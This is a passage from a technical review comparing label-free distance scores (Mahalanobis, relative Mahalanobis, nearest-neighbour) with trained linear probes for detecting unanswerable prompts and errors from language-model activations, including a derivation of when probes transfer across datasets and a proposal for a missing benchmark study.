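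Another possible remedy is to keep only the directions in which the reference activations vary most. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that the 8,192-coordinate activations they studied had an effective dimensionality below 100. Mahalanobis distance doesn't benefit from this concentration by itself, because dividing by the variance makes every remaining direction contribute equally on average. In one image experiment, *A Simple Fix* found that only the 120 highest-variance directions separated familiar from unfamiliar images. Using the top 76 directions raised the AUROC from about 75% to 80%, close to the relative score's 81%.

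The useful directions sometimes have low variance. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) recomputed the Mahalanobis distance for a range of image models, using only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. For one model, the distance worked best with mainly low-variance directions. Without test examples of what the score should detect, a user can't be sure which directions to drop.

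Nearest-neighbour distance has the same weakness because it also adds up differences over all coordinates. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) compares how well nearest neighbours and linear probes identify which of 30 personas a language model's activations come from.

| Model | Neighbours, all coordinates | Neighbours, 10 directions | Linear probe |
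|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Qwen | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The figures are areas under the curve averaged over the personas. The ten directions came from the weights of a trained probe, so this improvement requires labels. Identifying a persona is a different task from deciding whether to abstain, but the result shows that comparing neighbours in the full space can miss information that a linear probe can extract from the same activations.

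### Small shifts in all the other coordinates

If a new kind of unanswerable prompt does not change the first coordinate but shifts each of the other 4,095 by 0.3 standard deviations, the old probe's AUROC is exactly 0.5, because it uses only the first coordinate.

The squared distance rises by 4,095 × 0.3² ≈ 369 on average. The difference in squared distance between a random prompt of the new kind and a random answerable one has a standard deviation of about 134, so the AUROC is about Φ(369/134) = 0.997. The distance detects the new prompts because it adds up thousands of small differences. A single coordinate shifted by 0.3 standard deviations would give an AUROC of only 0.58.

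The old probe fails on the new kind of unanswerable prompt because its training data contained no examples of it. A probe trained on such examples would do better than the distance score, which needs none. But the distance score would be just as high for answerable prompts whose activations shift in the same way, so Agnimo and colleagues recommend reading it as a signal of how familiar a prompt is.

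Linear probes also cannot detect some differences, even with labels. If unanswerable prompts have the same mean as answerable ones but 10% more variance in every coordinate, any weighted sum of the coordinates has the same average for both groups, and the probe's AUROC is 0.5. The squared distance averages about 410 more for the unanswerable prompts, and its AUROC is about 0.999. But if the unanswerable prompts have 10% less variance, they lie closer to the reference mean, and the distance ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order.

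### How far real activations fit the examples

These figures assume that the activations are Gaussian, with independent coordinates and an exactly known covariance. If the coordinates are correlated but the other two assumptions hold, the figures still apply after whitening, which means multiplying the activations by S^(−½). Whitening makes the coordinates uncorrelated, and uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates are independent. The shifts in the examples are then shifts along the whitened directions.

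The Gaussian assumption matters more for the distance than for the probe. A probe's score is a single weighted sum, which can be close to Gaussian even if the full set of activations isn't. The distance depends on how thousands of coordinates vary together. Suppose the length of the activation vector varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 5%. Squared length then varies by about 10%, which increases the standard deviation of D from 90 to about 420. With that much variation, the rise of 369 in the second example gives an AUROC of about 0.73, and the rise of 9 in the first is practically undetectable.

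In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested several of these assumptions on real activations from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of their three datasets, the model reads either a factual or a hallucinated answer, so their probes detected hallucinated answers rather than unanswerable prompts.

In some ways the data resembled the first example. The difference between the class means lay along a direction that accounted for less than 3% of the total variance, and removing that direction lowered the AUROC from 0.928 to 0.499. On one dataset, the 20 largest variances of the two classes also had correlations above 0.96, which is consistent with equal covariances, though two classes can have similar variances along different directions. Tests rejected a Gaussian distribution for both classes in every case, but the skewness was moderate.

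The least realistic assumption is that the covariance is known exactly. With 4,096 coordinates and no more than 4,096 reference prompts, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. With somewhat more prompts, the inverse exists but is very noisy. When Lee and colleagues whitened the activations before fitting their probe, the AUROC dropped from 0.952 to 0.790, which they attribute to amplified noise in low-variance directions. Mahalanobis distance applies the same rescaling, so it can amplify the same noise.

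### What determines whether a probe transfers

Suppose we fit a probe with weights w on one dataset and apply it to another. Assume that both classes in the new data are Gaussian with the same covariance S, and that their means differ by δ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the mean of the unanswerable class and μ₀ is the mean of the answerable class.

1. The probe's scores w·h have means that differ by wᵀδ, and each class's scores have variance wᵀSw.
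2. The difference between a random unanswerable and a random answerable score therefore has mean wᵀδ and variance 2wᵀSw. The AUROC is Φ(wᵀδ / √(2wᵀSw)).
3. The best linear probe for the new data has weights w* = S⁻¹δ, so δ = Sw* and wᵀδ = wᵀSw*.
4. Let Δ = √(δᵀS⁻¹δ), the Mahalanobis distance between the two class means (not squared this time). Because δ = Sw*, this also equals √(w*ᵀSw*).

Now define

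c = wᵀSw* / (√(wᵀSw) √(w*ᵀSw*))

and the result of step 2 becomes

AUROC = Φ(cΔ/√2)

Δ measures how well the best possible probe could separate the new classes. The quantity c is the covariance-weighted cosine between the old probe and that best probe, which equals the correlation between their scores among prompts of the same class. With Δ = 3, the old probe reaches 0.98 if c is 1, 0.86 if c is 0.5, and 0.70 if c is 0.25. It performs at chance if c is 0, as in the second example above, and falls below 0.5 if c is negative.

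Limited training data also lowers c, even when the dataset stays the same. In the example with one shifted coordinate, suppose the probe is the difference between the means of 400 unanswerable and 400 answerable prompts, the number Slobodkin and colleagues used for training. Sampling error adds a variance of 2/400 = 0.005 in each coordinate, or about 20 over 4,096 coordinates, which is more than the squared shift of 9. This lowers c to about 0.55 and the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.88.

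Covariance weighting can change the sign of the cosine between two probes. Suppose the within-class variances are 4 and 0.25, the old probe has weights (1, 3), and the best new probe has weights (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they appear to point in nearly opposite directions. But prompts vary much more along the first coordinate, where the probes agree, so c is 0.28. Here Δ is 2.5, and the old probe gets an AUROC of 0.69.

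The ordinary cosine can be low even when c is not, which complicates one common explanation for failed transfer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) uses the ordinary cosine to argue that probes fail to transfer because the directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular. Lee and colleagues used the same measure and found an average of only 0.12 between the mean differences from different datasets, compared with 0.85 between two halves of the same dataset. The cosine was still informative, since across six transfers between datasets they found a correlation of 0.86 between it and the AUROC.

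### Testing the formula

Ying and colleagues trained probes to detect several kinds of false or dishonest statement in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, then tested each probe on the other kinds. A straight-line fit to a covariance-weighted cosine, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity, accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. One probe was trained on data in which the model was asked to play a dishonest person, so true statements counted as lies. Its AUROC on ordinary true and false statements was about 0.28, the value the formula gives for cΔ ≈ −0.8.

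Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the test to three models, several layers and 24 datasets, adding gender classification and standard language tasks. R² was at least 0.93 in every condition for the Mahalanobis cosine but fell as low as 0.06 for the ordinary cosine.

These results support the formula, but their cosine, m, isn't quite c. It is weighted by the covariance of all the new prompts together, which includes the gap between the classes, instead of the covariance within each class. When Δ is large, m = cΔ/√(4 + (cΔ)²). Combined with the formula for AUROC, this gives nearly a straight line, AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56m, over most of the range. At m = 0.5, for example, the exact value is 0.79 and the line gives 0.78. Plotted against c, the formula is S-shaped, and R² for a straight line was only 0.83. The most direct check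 was to calculate cΔ from half of the new data and measure the AUROC on the other half, and the results mostly fell on the predicted curve.

The straight line also depends on Δ being large. The second paper's estimates of Δ range from 22 to more than 2,700, but they are probably much too high because they came from fewer examples than the activations had coordinates. An AUROC of 0.95 requires a Δ of only about 2.3. If Δ were 3, the middle of the line would have a slope of 0.47 instead of 0.56, and datasets with different values of Δ would no longer share one line. The fit was also weaker (R² of 0.79) when the reference direction for the new data was the difference in means instead of a logistic probe. None of the datasets tested answerability.

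One probe can detect two kinds of unanswerability even when the c between them is low. Suppose one kind shifts the first coordinate by 3 and another shifts the second by 3. A probe trained on either kind alone gets 0.98 on that kind and 0.5 on the other. A probe that weights the two coordinates equally has c = 0.71 for each kind and gets 0.93 on both. With ten such kinds, a probe with ten equal weights gets 0.75 on each. In the truthfulness experiments, a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, including those to which the other probes failed to transfer.

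### Why c requires labels from the new data

The definition of c includes w*, which depends on the difference between the average unanswerable and answerable activations in the new data. Without labels, we can measure the overall covariance of the activations and the spread of the old probe's scores, but we can't tell which prompts are answerable.

Suppose the activations for prompts in a new application form four equal clusters at (1.5, 1.5), (1.5, −1.5), (−1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), and the old probe's score is the first coordinate. If the two clusters on the right are unanswerable, c is 1. If the top two are unanswerable, c is 0, and if the left two are, c is −1. The activations are identical in all three cases, so no calculation on them alone can distinguish a probe that works from one that fails or one that ranks prompts backwards.

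Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their measure needs labelled data from the new task. They suggest that unsupervised methods might find the new direction instead, but any such method would rely on an assumption about which difference among the prompts corresponds to answerability. Someone who has labels can measure the old probe's AUROC directly or train a new probe, so the formula is more useful for explaining a transfer result than for predicting one.

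## What happened when both kinds of score were run on the same inputs?

To find out which kind of score works better on a real model, researchers have to run both on the same inputs, because calculations with invented activations can't show this. At least three groups have done so, but each tried to detect something different: a text from an unfamiliar source, a text that the model misclassified, or a click in the wrong place. None of them tested the scores on unanswerable prompts.

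### Texts from an unfamiliar source

In 2022, Ren and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on two models. One was PEGASUS, which wrote short summaries and which they had trained further on BBC articles. The other translated English into French and was trained on WMT15, a collection of sentence pairs from a 2015 translation competition. They counted any text from another source as a positive case, even if the model summarised or translated it well.

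The summarisation experiments used reference and background sets of 10,000 texts each, and tested the scores on two near sources, both news, and three far ones. Every AUROC below is for a score that uses only the input, so a system could compute the score before the model generates any output.

| Source of the positive cases | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
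| CNN and Daily Mail (near) | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.887 | 0.997 |
| Newsroom, 38 news publications (near) | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.743 | 0.959 |
| Reddit stories (far) | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Forum discussions (far) | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.961 | 0.999 |
| Chat dialogues (far) | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.955 | 0.998 |

On the far sources, relative Mahalanobis distance was within 0.002 of the classifier, and the weakest score reached 0.944. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the scores ranged from 0.651 to 0.997. This fits the earlier calculations, in which Mahalanobis distance detected a large shift but missed a small one. Nearest-neighbour distance ranked second on CNN and Daily Mail articles but last on Newsroom.

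Ren and colleagues trained the classifier to separate BBC articles from web text. This needed no extra labeling because the two collections were already separate. Relative Mahalanobis distance used the same two collections, so the experiment compares fitting a boundary between them with fitting a Gaussian to each.

Distances computed from the model's summaries did much better on CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.958 for the relative version. This may be because the model's whole summary for many CNN articles was "All images are copyrighted", which looks nothing like a real summary.

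### When failing to detect a source is the right result

In the translation experiment, Ren and colleagues also measured translation quality with BLEURT, an automatic score that compares a translation with a human one and here runs from 0 to 1. Translations of held-out sentences from the familiar source averaged 0.674.

| Source of the positive cases | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Classifier | Translation quality |
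|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal texts | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 | 0.781 |
| News test set from 2014 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.864 | 0.731 |
| Medical texts | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.643 |
| IT texts | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.928 | 0.588 |
| Reddit comments | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.565 |
| Subtitles | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.552 |
| Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.491 |

Relative distance beat the classifier by 0.02 to 0.03 on medical texts, IT texts and subtitles. With single sentences from C4 as the background set, its lead shrank to less than 0.01 on medical and IT texts, and it fell slightly behind on subtitles.

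No score detected the legal texts. Relative distance had an AUROC of 0.389, so legal sentences usually scored as more familiar than held-out sentences from the familiar source. Shared vocabulary may explain this, since 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal test set also occurred in a sample of the training data, the highest share for any source.

This result is poor for detection but good for abstention, because the model translated legal texts better than anything else. The classifier detected the 2014 news set fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but the model translated that set better than the held-out familiar sentences. A system that abstained on the news texts would have withheld good translations.

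### Near and far sources

The classifier and relative distance also differ in a way that AUROC doesn't show, because each AUROC figure compares a single source with the familiar one. When Ren and colleagues plotted the summarisation scores for all the sources together, the classifier's scores for near and far sources largely overlapped. The relative distance scores for near sources fell between those for the BBC articles and those for the far sources.

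The model summarised some unfamiliar sources better than others. Human raters scored 100 summaries from each of four sources, and the average scores out of 5 were about 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat dialogues. A sensible system might therefore summarise the CNN articles and decline the chats. A threshold on relative distance would do roughly that, but a classifier threshold that rejects the chats would also reject many of the CNN articles, even though the classifier's AUROC was 0.997.

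The classifier is probably weak here because it uses only one direction. A chat can differ from BBC articles in many more ways than a CNN article does and still be no further along the direction that best separates BBC articles from web text.

Relative distance helped identify sources that the model summarised badly, but within the familiar source, the BBC, it gave almost no information about which articles would get a bad summary. Across all four rated sources, summaries of articles with smaller distances tended to have higher human ratings, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.336 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Among BBC articles alone, the correlation was 0.015.

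### Misclassified texts

Zabolotnyi and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on more recent language models. They fine-tuned five models, including Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 1.7B, on seven text-classification tasks, and counted each misclassified text as a positive case. Every text had a correct class, so the comparison tested error detection on answerable inputs.

The probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activation, trained on labels for whether the model had classified each text correctly. The main Mahalanobis scores used a separate mean for each class, so they needed the task's labels but no record of the model's errors. Zabolotnyi and colleagues also tested a version with one overall mean, which is closer to a label-free score for prompts.

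The table below shows the AUROCs for Qwen3 1.7B on six of the tasks. The last column is for the entropy of the model's output probabilities, which is highest when every class has the same probability.

| Task | Mahalanobis, one mean | Relative Mahalanobis | Final-layer probe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 0.506 | 0.643 | 0.638 | 0.738 |
| 27 emotions (GoEmotions) | 0.485 | 0.525 | 0.609 | 0.659 |
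| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.610 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| 20 discussion topics (20 Newsgroups) | 0.631 | 0.843 | 0.724 | 0.856 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-5) | 0.496 | 0.571 | 0.562 | 0.598 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.611 | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.846 |

The probe and relative distance each did better on some tasks. Relative distance did better on 20 Newsgroups in all five models, by 0.04 to 0.12, and the probe did better on IMDB in all five, by 0.01 to 0.06. Zabolotnyi and colleagues ranked 13 methods on each of the 35 combinations of model and task. The average rank was 6.0 for the final-layer probe, 6.7 for relative distance, 9.1 for Mahalanobis distance with class means, and 9.6 for Mahalanobis distance with one mean. Entropy, which requires no fitting once the model can do the task, had an average rank of 3.2.

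The class means may account for much of relative distance's success. Subtracting the background distance leaves a score that mostly reflects how closely a text resembles its nearest class. The model's output probabilities carry similar information, and on 20 Newsgroups relative distance came within 0.013 of entropy. Having many classes isn't enough for relative distance to work well, since it was close to chance on GoEmotions. Prompts usually have no classes, so the version with one mean is a better guide to how a label-free score for abstention might perform. That version was near chance on half of the tasks in the table.

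The probe may also have performed below its potential. Zabolotnyi and colleagues suggest that the more complex methods overfitted because the datasets were too small. The choice of layer also mattered, as probes on the middle layer had an average rank of 8.7 and those a quarter of the way through the model had 9.9. Lavi and colleagues' procedure selected layers near the middle for answerability, so the best layer for predicting an error may not be the best one for detecting an unanswerable prompt.

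### Clicks in the wrong place

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, testing 27 scores on four datasets. Four open-weight models received a screenshot and an instruction and chose where to click. A click outside the correct button or field counted as a positive case. Each of 50 random splits used 20% of each dataset for fitting and the rest for testing.

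Among the scores computed from hidden states, a trained probe came first in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and relative Mahalanobis distance came first in the other two. Six of those 14 probes were logistic regressions, and eight were small neural networks, which can pick up patterns that a linear probe can't. Plain Mahalanobis distance did badly. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, its AUROC was 0.506, 0.386 and 0.476 on three of the datasets, while the best probes reached 0.817, 0.883 and 0.786.

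This is stronger evidence for probes than the text-classification results, but it isn't a clean comparison of labelled and label-free methods. Kumar and colleagues' formula for Mahalanobis distance uses the mean and covariance of a single class, which suggests that fitting the distances also required knowing which clicks were correct. If so, the probes did better even though the distances also used some label information.

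In their analysis of what they call transfer, Kumar and colleagues found that the 27 scores ranked similarly across datasets for a given model, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. A developer who finds that probes work best on one dataset can therefore expect them to do well on another after refitting. But Kumar and colleagues refitted every score on each dataset, so their results don't show whether a probe or a distance fitted on one dataset works on another without refitting.

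### A label-free score that transferred better

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, did compare a label-free score with trained estimators across datasets. They used three reasoning models and four benchmarks, and a positive case was a wrong answer. Their score comes from the model's own vocabulary instead of a reference set:

1. Choose words that express doubt, such as words for ambiguity or missing information, and words that express certainty.
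2. Use the model's average mapping from activations to output words to find the direction in the activations that corresponds to each word.
3. Average the directions for each group of words and subtract certainty from doubt.
4. Measure how well the activation at the end of the model's reasoning lines up with the resulting directions, and multiply this by the average entropy of the model's predictions during the reasoning.

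Braun and colleagues' score transferred more reliably than the trained estimators. This supports the idea that a score fitted to one dataset's labels can pick up features that don't carry over to others. It is weaker support for distance scores, because they depend on a reference set, while the words for doubt used in Braun and colleagues' score stay the same across datasets. Their score is also available only after the model has finished reasoning, so it can't be used to decide whether to start.

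One of their preliminary tests comes closer to testing answerability. They compared activations for pairs of prompts designed to leave information missing without saying so. The difference corresponded to output words such as "cannot" and "unable". This suggests that the missing information affected the activations in a recognisable way, but the test didn't measure how reliably a score could detect it.

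### What is missing for unanswerable prompts

No published study appears to have run both label-free distances and answerability probes on the same answerable and unanswerable prompts and tested them across datasets. The main comparison therefore relies on indirect evidence from tests of detecting inputs from unfamiliar sources and detecting wrong answers.

Several studies include part of the comparison between distance scores and supervised probes. Kamiński and colleagues tested probes on six answerability datasets, and Lavi and colleagues compared a trained classifier with the difference-in-means direction on four. Neither study included a distance score. Agnimo and colleagues included Mahalanobis distance scores among 46 estimators but no trained probe. One of their tasks asks about things that don't exist, but every prompt in it is unanswerable, and a positive case is a response that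 accepts the false premise. The AUROC therefore measures how well a score separates a model's failures to abstain from its successes, not how well it separates unanswerable prompts from answerable ones.

The missing study could start from Kamiński and colleagues' six datasets, which contain about 600 prompts each, half of them unanswerable. Two datasets cover missing information in mathematics problems, two cover missing information in passages, and two cover questions that nobody can answer. The study would compute plain Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances from the same activations as the probes. It would also need to fix the layer in advance or report results for every layer, because choosing the layer where probes work best would favour the probes.

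Mahalanobis distance requires an invertible covariance matrix, and the 300 answerable prompts in each dataset are too few to produce one. The original datasets could supply thousands more, but the estimate would still be noisy. A standard fix is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix, such as one with equal variances and no correlations. The researchers would have to choose the amount of shrinkage without using unanswerable prompts, or the distance would no longer be label-free.

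The reference sets should also vary. One could contain only answerable prompts, and others could include a known share of unanswerable ones. To see why the share matters, suppose again that unanswerable prompts are 3 standard deviations higher along one coordinate, and that the distance uses only that coordinate.

| Unanswerable share of the reference set | Reference mean | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.97 |
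| 10% | 0.3 | 0.94 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.50 |

When half the prompts in the reference set are unanswerable, the mean lies halfway between the two classes, so both are equally far from it. A company's own prompts might make a good reference set if few are unanswerable, but a useless one if many are.

With six datasets, each score can be fitted on one and tested on the other five, which gives 30 transfer results. Each result would be an AUROC within one test dataset, so even a high one wouldn't rule out that the score mainly tracks unfamiliarity. A further test could mix datasets by taking scores fitted on UMWP's word problems and using UMWP's unanswerable problems as the positive cases and answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions as the negative cases. A score that tracks answerability would rank the word problems higher, while one that mainly tracks unfamiliarity would rank the SQuAD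 questions higher and have an AUROC below 0.5.

Minimal pairs would help explain a poor distance score. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, the distance had an AUROC of only 0.53 because random prompts differ in many irrelevant ways. Suppose instead that an answerable prompt and its unanswerable version differ only in the first coordinate, which is x for the answerable version and x + 3 for the unanswerable one. Their squared distances differ by (x + 3)² − x² = 6x + 9. This is positive whenever x is above −1.5, so the unanswerable version scores higher in 93% of pairs.

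If real distances ordered most pairs correctly but had a low AUROC, the missing detail would be affecting the distances, but differences in topic and wording would be hiding the effect. A better background set might then help. If the distances ordered only half of the pairs correctly, there would be little effect for a better background set to recover. A deployed system receives only one version of each prompt, so it would need a high AUROC in either case.

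The study would also need simple baselines: prompt length, a surface-text classifier, and a classifier like the one Ren and colleagues trained to separate reference prompts from general text. The last baseline would show whether a probe's advantage comes from its answerability labels or just from fitting a boundary directly. Sample size would limit how small a difference the study could detect. With 300 prompts of each class, an AUROC of 0.8 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.035, so a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 on one dataset would be little evidence that one method is better.

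## How well do probes work on the dataset they were trained on?

Probes usually separate answerable from unanswerable prompts almost perfectly when they are tested on new prompts from their training dataset. Kamiński and colleagues measured this on SUM, UMWP, SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware, using six open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Averaged over the four datasets, the AUROC on held-out prompts ranged from 0.94 for Ministral 3 8B to 0.98 for Qwen3.6 27B. On SelfAware it was about 0.995, which means that the probe misordered about one in 200 pairs of an answerable and an unanswerable prompt. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose each model's layer by its average AUROC on the same tests.

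Because a probe can fit even random labels on its training prompts, Kamiński and colleagues also retrained the probes on shuffled labels as a control. The retrained probes scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on held-out prompts, so the probes trained on the real labels had learned something that carries over to new prompts from the same dataset. This control can't show what they learned. If every unanswerable question contained the word "future", a probe that detected only that word would score perfectly, and a probe trained on shuffled labels would still score about 0.5.

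A simple probe may not be enough for long prompts. In *LatentRefusal*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect questions that a database can't answer, for example because it lacks the necessary column. They argue that a linear classifier on pooled activations can miss such a small detail in a long description of the database. Their detector, a small neural network that takes the activations of all tokens as input, reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 88.5% on four datasets.

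### Correct, wrong and unanswerable

Many abstention systems rely on output confidence, which comes from the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer. Wagner compared output confidence with activations on SelfAware, using 120 or 150 questions of each class per model. One logistic regression used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first-token prediction as measures of confidence. Another used the activation at the last token of the prompt. Wagner trained each regression to predict whether a question was answerable and, separately, whether the model answered an answerable question correctly.

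| Model | Confidence, correct or wrong | Confidence, answerable or not | Activation, correct or wrong | Activation, answerable or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Splitting the questions into three groups explains the low figures in the second column. For Gemma, average confidence in standardised units was 0.77 for correctly answered questions, −0.23 for wrongly answered ones and −0.05 for unanswerable ones, so a threshold on confidence treats the last two groups almost alike. The probe's average scores for the same groups, where higher means answerable, were 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90, so it clearly separated unanswerable questions from the other two groups. The other four models showed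 much the same pattern.

Confidence would probably do better in a stronger model. Gemma answered only 28% of the answerable questions correctly, and confidence can't distinguish the ones it got wrong from unanswerable questions. If confidence in each group were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, Gemma's averages would give an AUROC of about 0.53, close to the measured 0.56. With the same averages but 90% of the answerable questions answered correctly, the AUROC would be about 0.69.

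The probe may have grouped correct and wrong answers together only because they had the same label in training. To check this, Wagner trained a second probe without any wrongly answered questions, so that it could use signs that the model knew the answer. This probe still separated wrongly answered questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, but for separating correct from wrong answers, the AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.70.

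The check doesn't rule out that the probe detects the style of the questions' sources instead of answerability. Correctly and wrongly answered questions come from the same sources, so a probe that detects style would produce the same pattern.

### How much of this is vocabulary?

Surface-text baselines score well on SelfAware using vocabulary alone. Wagner's classifier, which is given only the set of words in a question, had an AUROC of 0.87. Kamiński and colleagues used TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rarer words, and got 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ, where the two classes come from different sources.

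*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats a classifier based on prompt features, and that most probing studies omit this comparison. By that standard, the evidence from SelfAware is much weaker than an AUROC of 0.995 suggests. The probe still beats TF-IDF, misordering about one pair in 200 compared with about one in 17, but a better text classifier, such as one that uses word order, might close part of the gap.

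*Structured but Silent* (2026) compared probes with stronger text classifiers on a different property, the capabilities that a request calls for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got every label right for 60% of 220 requests with misleading wording, compared with 36% to 39% for three text classifiers, one of which used sentence embeddings. The same probes scored 94% on ordinary requests. They had evidently learned more than vocabulary, but the drop to 60% suggests that they also relied on it.

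Kamiński and colleagues also tried to remove the vocabulary signal from the activations. They fitted a model that predicts each activation from the prompt's TF-IDF features, subtracted the prediction, and trained a probe on what was left. On SelfAware, this probe had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92. In a separate test on the questions that TF-IDF misclassified, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99. Neither test rules out every difference between the sources, because questions from Quora and TriviaQA can also differ in word order and tone.

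### Minimal pairs

Minimal pairs are a stronger control because the two classes contain nearly the same words. On the pairs in SUM and MuSiQue, TF-IDF had AUROCs of 0.24 and 0.48. On the mathematics and passage datasets, the probes' AUROCs were 0.44 to 0.72 higher than TF-IDF's.

The word classifier's score of 0.24 is well below chance, probably because of how the data was split. With five random folds, the other version of a test problem is in the training data about 80% of the time. That version has almost the same words but the opposite label, so a word classifier tends to predict the wrong class. The probes still succeeded under the same conditions, so vocabulary can't explain their results on these datasets.

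Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, built matched pairs of their own. In 800 pairs of mathematics prompts and 800 pairs of Python prompts, one version has an answer and the other breaks a rule, as when a prompt asks for cot(−540°), which is undefined. Prompt length predicted the label no better than chance (0.498). Du and Hu scored each prompt in four steps:

1. Find the 100 directions along which the activations of answerable training prompts vary most.
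2. Remove those directions from every activation.
3. Compute the difference in means from what remains.
4. Score a new prompt by the cosine between its remaining activation and that difference.

The average AUROC across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters was 0.939 with the second step and 0.907 without it. This difference fits the earlier calculations, in which variation in topic and wording hid a small signal.

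The labels mattered a great deal. When Du and Hu searched the same remaining activations for a useful direction without labels, the best of four methods reached only 0.675. *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (Du, 2026) also used no labels, and measured how far prompts lay from a reference set of answerable prompts. This distance did better on mathematics prompts, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84 in three models, but gave no reliable signal on factual prompts.

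Du and Hu's average also hides large differences between kinds of impossible prompt. The table below gives the range across eight models from an earlier round of their experiments.

| Why the prompt has no answer | Example | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by zero | 84 ÷ 0 | 0.970 | 1.000 |
| Inverse sine or cosine out of range | arcsin(2) | 0.746 | 0.990 |
| Undefined trigonometric value | tan(π/2) | 0.674 | 0.870 |
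| Matrix without an inverse | Rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | 0.552 | 0.958 |

In the first example, the zero after the division sign reveals the answer, but no single symbol does so for the matrix, where the model has to calculate that 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 is zero. Du and Hu tested five alternative explanations, including length and difficulty, but not vocabulary. Some of their high average may therefore come from prompts that a simple text classifier could also detect.

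Probes trained on conversations did little better than text classifiers. Kamiński and colleagues wrote conversations in which the user reveals one fact per turn, and labelled each turn by whether the task could be solved yet. Probes trained on these turns reached about 0.93, and a TF-IDF classifier on the user's messages reached 0.91. Among turns at the same position in the conversation, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81 and the TF-IDF classifier reached 0.79.

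### When both classes share a source

All of CREPE's questions come from the same Reddit forum, so those with false premises don't differ in source from those without. Wagner sampled 500 of each and tested on half of the sample. The word baseline fell to 0.59, and the logistic probes fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. The difference-in-means direction did better than both in all five models, scoring 0.74 to 0.78.

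With about 250 test questions in each class, an AUROC near 0.7 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.045. The probes' lead over the word baseline is larger than that. The difference-in-means probe's lead over the logistic probe is less certain, since all five models were tested on the same questions. If that lead is real, the logistic probe may have overfitted its few hundred training questions, in which case a stronger penalty would have helped.

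Wagner concludes that most of the near-perfect separation on SelfAware is specific to that benchmark. However, the size of the drop on CREPE doesn't measure the vocabulary effect, because the kind of unanswerability also changed. A model may need to know a particular fact about power plants to detect a false premise, but it can recognise a question about the meaning of life as unanswerable without specialist knowledge. The probes' success on minimal pairs also suggests that removing vocabulary cues doesn't by itself lower their performance to 0.7.

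A trained classifier can also do little better than chance on test data from its own dataset. In *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, Kim, Song and Lim (2026) trained classifiers on activations from InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, using 7,000 pairs of images and questions. They balanced the two classes across five kinds of edit, such as masking part of the image, and put all versions of a source question in the same split. A small neural network had an AUROC of 0.772 on its training data, 0.559 on validation data and 0.515 on test data. Linear probes scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on the test data.

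Kim and colleagues note that the information could still be present in a form their classifiers couldn't extract. The labels may also have been hard to learn, since annotators marked about a third of the unanswerable examples simply as difficult to understand. But the result shows why only held-out data can establish that a probe works, and why success with text doesn't guarantee success with images.

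### What a high AUROC says about the model

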